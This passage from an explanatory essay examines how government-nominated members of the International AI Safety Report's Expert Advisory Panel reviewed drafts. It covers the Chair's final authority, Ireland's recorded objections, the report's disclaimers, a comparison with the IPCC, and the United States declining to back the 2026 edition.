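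The usual reply is that panel members only advise, so an official could press a government's case but couldn't write it into the text. This is a fairly good answer, and it also explains an apparent double standard. Oweke reports that in the negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominations, while the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Many of those northern governments had already sent officials to advise Bengio. But members of the UN panel are responsible for the report itself, so a government would gain more by influencing them.

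Open recruitment doesn't remove outside interests either. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the UN's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies. None of the 33 members of the January 2025 Expert Advisory Panel did. An official's job title at least shows where their loyalties lie, which is less true of a professor who drafts government guidelines.

The other common objection to nomination is that nominees' expertise is uneven. Supporters can answer that the writing group and the senior advisers supply most of the science, and that a nominee can consult specialists at home, as Ireland's did. Such consultation works best in countries with many AI researchers, which are also the countries that least need a panel seat to be heard.

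Governments could easily fix some of these problems and still choose their own representatives. Each could publish which ministry made the nomination, why it chose that person, and what other interests the person has. Readers would then know about Albalawi's company and Ravindran's work on India's guidelines without looking for a profile on another website.

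## How the panel reviewed the report and what its backing meant

Governments chose the nominees, but neither had a vote on the text. A nominee who still objected at the end of the review could ask for the objection to appear in the report, and only one is known to have done so.

### The review on paper

The UK government set out the procedure in paragraphs 24, 28 and 31 to 33 of the principles and procedures:

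1. The panel meets at least twice while each report is in preparation. Bengio chairs the meetings, and the members give feedback on drafts.
2. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits that follow.
3. Bengio and the secretariat try to reach consensus among the members on the content.
4. If the members still disagree after the meetings, Bengio makes the final decision.
5. The panel receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree may have their differing views noted, in footnotes or in an appendix.

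Bengio makes his decision before the near-final version goes out, so a differing view records an objection he has already rejected and doesn't lead to changes in the text. Paragraph 17 gives him the final say on the content in any case.

The rules don't define consensus or set a quorum, and they don't require Bengio to give reasons for rejecting a comment. They also don't require anyone to publish the comments, although their first principle is that the process should be "open and publicly known". Outsiders therefore learn what a nominee asked for only if the nominee talks about it or records a differing view.

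### The review in practice

In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope and later providing feedback on the full draft". Shaping the scope was probably the better chance to influence the report, because adding a missing subject is hard once a full draft exists. But the nominees had little time, as the interim report came out fifteen weeks after the UK announced the panel. In a closing note, Bengio conceded that the rush had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly".

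In the same note, Bengio wrote that he had "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest", yet three of the panel's members had company affiliations. He presumably didn't count government nominees, but being nominated by a government doesn't remove a conflict of interest.

The 2025 report has a good example of the Chair's authority. Bengio and colleagues finished writing it on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced that a new model, o3, had scored well above earlier models on tests, and Bengio added a note about the results under his own title as Chair. He told readers to bear in mind, when reading the report's risk assessments, that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote them. It is unclear whether the panel saw the note before publication. There was little time to consult the panel, because the note also discusses a model that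 the Chinese company DeepSeek released only in January 2025.

It isn't certain which rules applied to the 2026 report. The 2024 rules were due for an update beforehand, but as of October 2025 the UK government had not recorded one. Work on the report was well advanced by then, so the team was using either the old rules or new ones that the UK had not published.

Bengio and colleagues describe the review in the 2026 report. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society, and the writers and the Chair incorporated comments "where appropriate". The description mentions neither an attempt at consensus nor an option to record differing views, though it is short and may simply omit these steps. Read literally, it gives a government's nominee much the same role as a reviewer from Microsoft.

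### Ireland's objections

The interim report ends with a chapter called "Differing views". It has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee.

The first is about the report's tone, which Seoighe found "excessively negative". He granted that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could make readers think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

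In the second entry he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, from a social as well as a technical angle, and to describe the regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He also wanted the report to cover human rights assessments, which check how a system would affect people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it. He called their absence "a significant omission".

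Seoighe had spoken in favour of the project before the interim report came out. In an interview for Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, he called the work crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate. The silence of the other 31 members is harder to interpret, since some may have agreed with the text and others may have settled their objections earlier or preferred not to dissent in public.

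There is a little evidence that the tone shifted in the 2025 report. Its introductory page includes the statement that AI helps people and organisations "most of the time, in most applications", which the interim report's equivalent page lacked. But the interim report had already opened its highlights with the benefits of AI, so the difference is small.

The chapter headings on societal impacts barely changed between the interim report and the 2025 report. Both have sections on the manipulation of public opinion, the labour market, the global divide in AI, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, but neither has one on education or democratic processes. The 2025 report added a section on the societal challenges facing policymakers, though the interim report already had one on societal risk factors.

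Seoighe told Silicon Republic in January 2025 that Ireland had raised human rights objections to earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had addressed them in later versions. He said Ireland wanted a reference to the effect on individuals and their rights. This was a smaller request than the one he recorded in May 2024, for coverage of formal assessments. The 2025 report's table of contents lists no section on human rights, so the additions are presumably in other sections.

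Seoighe can't take all the credit for these changes, and he didn't claim to. He described Irish experts in general as vocal on human rights, and 19 civil society bodies reviewed the 2025 draft. Any of them could have raised the same points.

The gain may not have lasted either. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left broader concerns, including human rights, fairness and privacy, to other assessments such as the UN panel's. Bengio wrote that this followed "extensive consultation" but did not say whom he consulted.

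Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 report has a chapter of differing views. That doesn't prove that everyone agreed, since paragraph 33 also allows differing views in footnotes. In the 2025 report, the contributors as a group say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they don't say who disagreed with whom.

### What a seat did not commit a government to

A country with a nominee on the panel had not approved the report, and each edition carries a disclaimer to that effect. The wording has changed over time:

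| Edition | Does the report represent the views of supporting governments? | Limits on the panel's role |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | It "does not" | None stated |
| 2025 report, January 2025 | It "does not" | None stated |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | It "does not" | "Technical feedback only"; no endorsement of any policy |
| 2026 report, February 2026 | It "does not necessarily" | Same as October 2025 |

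The disclaimers also apply to the views of the Chair and individual contributors. Taken literally, the earlier version is strange, because it means that the report doesn't represent the views of the Chair, who had the final decision on every word. "Not necessarily" is more sensible because it allows that some governments may agree with the findings, without attributing the findings to them.

The Key Update of October 2025 was the first to set out limits on the panel's role, stating that neither the report nor the panel endorses "any particular policy or regulatory approach". The report had been neutral on policy from the start, but the explicit statement about the panel was new. The update doesn't explain why it was added. One possible reason is that some governments had become nervous about being associated with anything that looked like global regulation, but nobody involved has confirmed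 this.

The panel's history also suggests a broader role than "technical feedback only". Seoighe's complaint about tone was not technical in the ordinary sense, and shaping a report's scope goes beyond feedback. Perhaps the panel's role had shrunk by 2025, or perhaps the phrase was mainly meant to reassure governments.

The claim that the writers were independent needs similar care. In the interim and 2025 reports, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the independent experts *writing* the report had full discretion over its content, which leaves out the panel. However, the summary of the 2026 report on Bengio's website mentions more than 100 contributing experts and then gives "these independent experts" full discretion (Bengio and colleagues). That would include the nominees, some of them serving officials, and it contradicts the report itself, which gives that discretion to the writing team.

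The UK government, by contrast, overstates how separate the report was from governments. On its page for the 2025 report, it claims there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That is defensible only if "influence" means control, because Ireland did influence the content if Seoighe is right. This wasn't improper, since the review existed to collect comments like Ireland's.

### The comparison with the climate panel

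When the UK government published the rules, it said they were "inspired by best practice" in initiatives such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate science. Stephen Clare, one of the 2026 report's two lead writers, said at a session in February 2026 that the report was "kind of trying to be like the IPCC report for AI", according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026).

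For both the International AI Safety Report and the IPCC, independent scientists summarise existing research without recommending policies. The two differ in what governments do at the end. IPCC member governments meet and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists in the room to keep the wording consistent with the underlying chapters. The process is slow, and a few determined governments can weaken a sentence. But governments then find it awkward to dispute a summary that their own delegations approved.

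No government approves any part of Bengio's report, not even the executive summary. A proposal for the UN's AI panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, falls between the two models:

| | IPCC summary for policymakers | Proposal by Morse and colleagues | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | Member governments, by consensus | A council of 40 states, by two-thirds vote if consensus fails | The Chair |
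| What an objecting government can do | Withhold agreement to a sentence | Add a footnote, or change the text with two-thirds support | Comment through its nominee, who may record a differing view (2024 rules) |

Morse and colleagues expected political support to bring a report more publicity and more effect on policy, so they wanted governments to have some control. They chose a two-thirds vote over the IPCC's consensus rule partly for speed, since they had an annual report in mind.

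Bengio's arrangement is the fastest of the three and the hardest for a government to obstruct, but it commits governments to almost nothing. This seems a reasonable tradeoff in a field that changes within months. However, a country's name on the report does not mean what it would on an IPCC report. A reader who knows the climate reports could easily assume that China and the UK had approved the AI report's findings, which they had not.

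### The United States and the 2026 report

On 3 February 2026, the day the 2026 report came out, TIME reported in its newsletter that the Trump administration had "declined to sign off on" it. Bengio confirmed this in an interview, saying the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He added that the wider the consensus around the world, the better. The Commerce Department, which had supplied both American nominees, did not respond to a request for comment.

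It is unclear what the United States declined to sign, because the 2024 rules have no signing step. The closest equivalent is the circulation of the near-final version, when a nominee could record a differing view or, presumably, a government could ask to be taken off the list. Such a request would fit the 2026 report, which lists 29 countries, whereas the 2025 report listed individuals. The secretariat may have asked each government whether it agreed to appear. Or "sign" may just be loose wording for staying on the panel.

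The United States was already off the list by 25 November, which also suggests that this was more than a last-minute reaction to the finished text. The American comments that Bengio mentioned were therefore probably on drafts from the summer or autumn, unless the Commerce Department kept commenting after it left the list.

Descriptions of the other countries' support vary widely. The Chair's press release, carried by AAP, described the report as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" whose members come from more than 30 countries and organisations. Clare told his audience in February that the countries and organisations themselves backed it. TIME made the strongest claim, writing that 30 governments and international organisations, including China, had "cosigned" it.

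The press release is the most accurate of these. Each government on the list had nominated someone who could comment on drafts and was supposed to promote the findings at home. It had also let its name appear, but none of this meant that it had endorsed the findings.

A few governments also contributed forewords, the only part of the report in which ministers speak for themselves. Across the three editions, these came from the UK, South Korea, France and India, the hosts of the four summits. Even there, the ministers mostly praise the project and the cooperation behind it.

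So the United States could withdraw little beyond its name and its nominee's future help. The refusal didn't delay the report or, as far as anyone has shown, change its text. Under a procedure like the IPCC's, the same objection could have held up the summary. Most of the American companies that had reviewed the 2025 report still reviewed this one, and OpenAI joined them.

The symbolic loss was larger, because most of the companies that build the most capable models are American. The report was meant to give governments a common view of the evidence, and it now lacked the backing of the government with the most direct authority over those companies.

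It is unclear whether the administration objected to something in the report or was leaving international projects in general, but more evidence supports the second explanation. The United States had completed its exits from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that too many international efforts on AI had promoted "burdensome regulations" or been influenced by Chinese companies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). About two weeks after the report came out, the American delegation argued at the Delhi summit for what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "the rejection of global governance".

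But a general dislike of global governance doesn't fully explain the decision. The report is non-binding and makes no policy recommendations, and no Chinese company appears among the credited reviewers of the 2026 edition. The United States also endorsed the Delhi Declaration, the summit's non-binding statement. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures. If so, the report should have been acceptable to Washington.

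One difference is that the emphasis at Delhi had moved from safety to the spread and use of AI, as Brookings also notes, whereas Bengio's report is about risks. An administration keen on adoption might gladly endorse the first and avoid the second. This is only a guess from the pattern of decisions, and it doesn't explain why the administration sent a new nominee in 2025 and commented on drafts before it left.

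No American official appears to have given a reason since. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", Nextgov reported. He also described talks with other countries about coordinating on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to physical infrastructure, though the administration had not yet reached a decision. The 2026 report covers cyberattacks and deepfakes at length.
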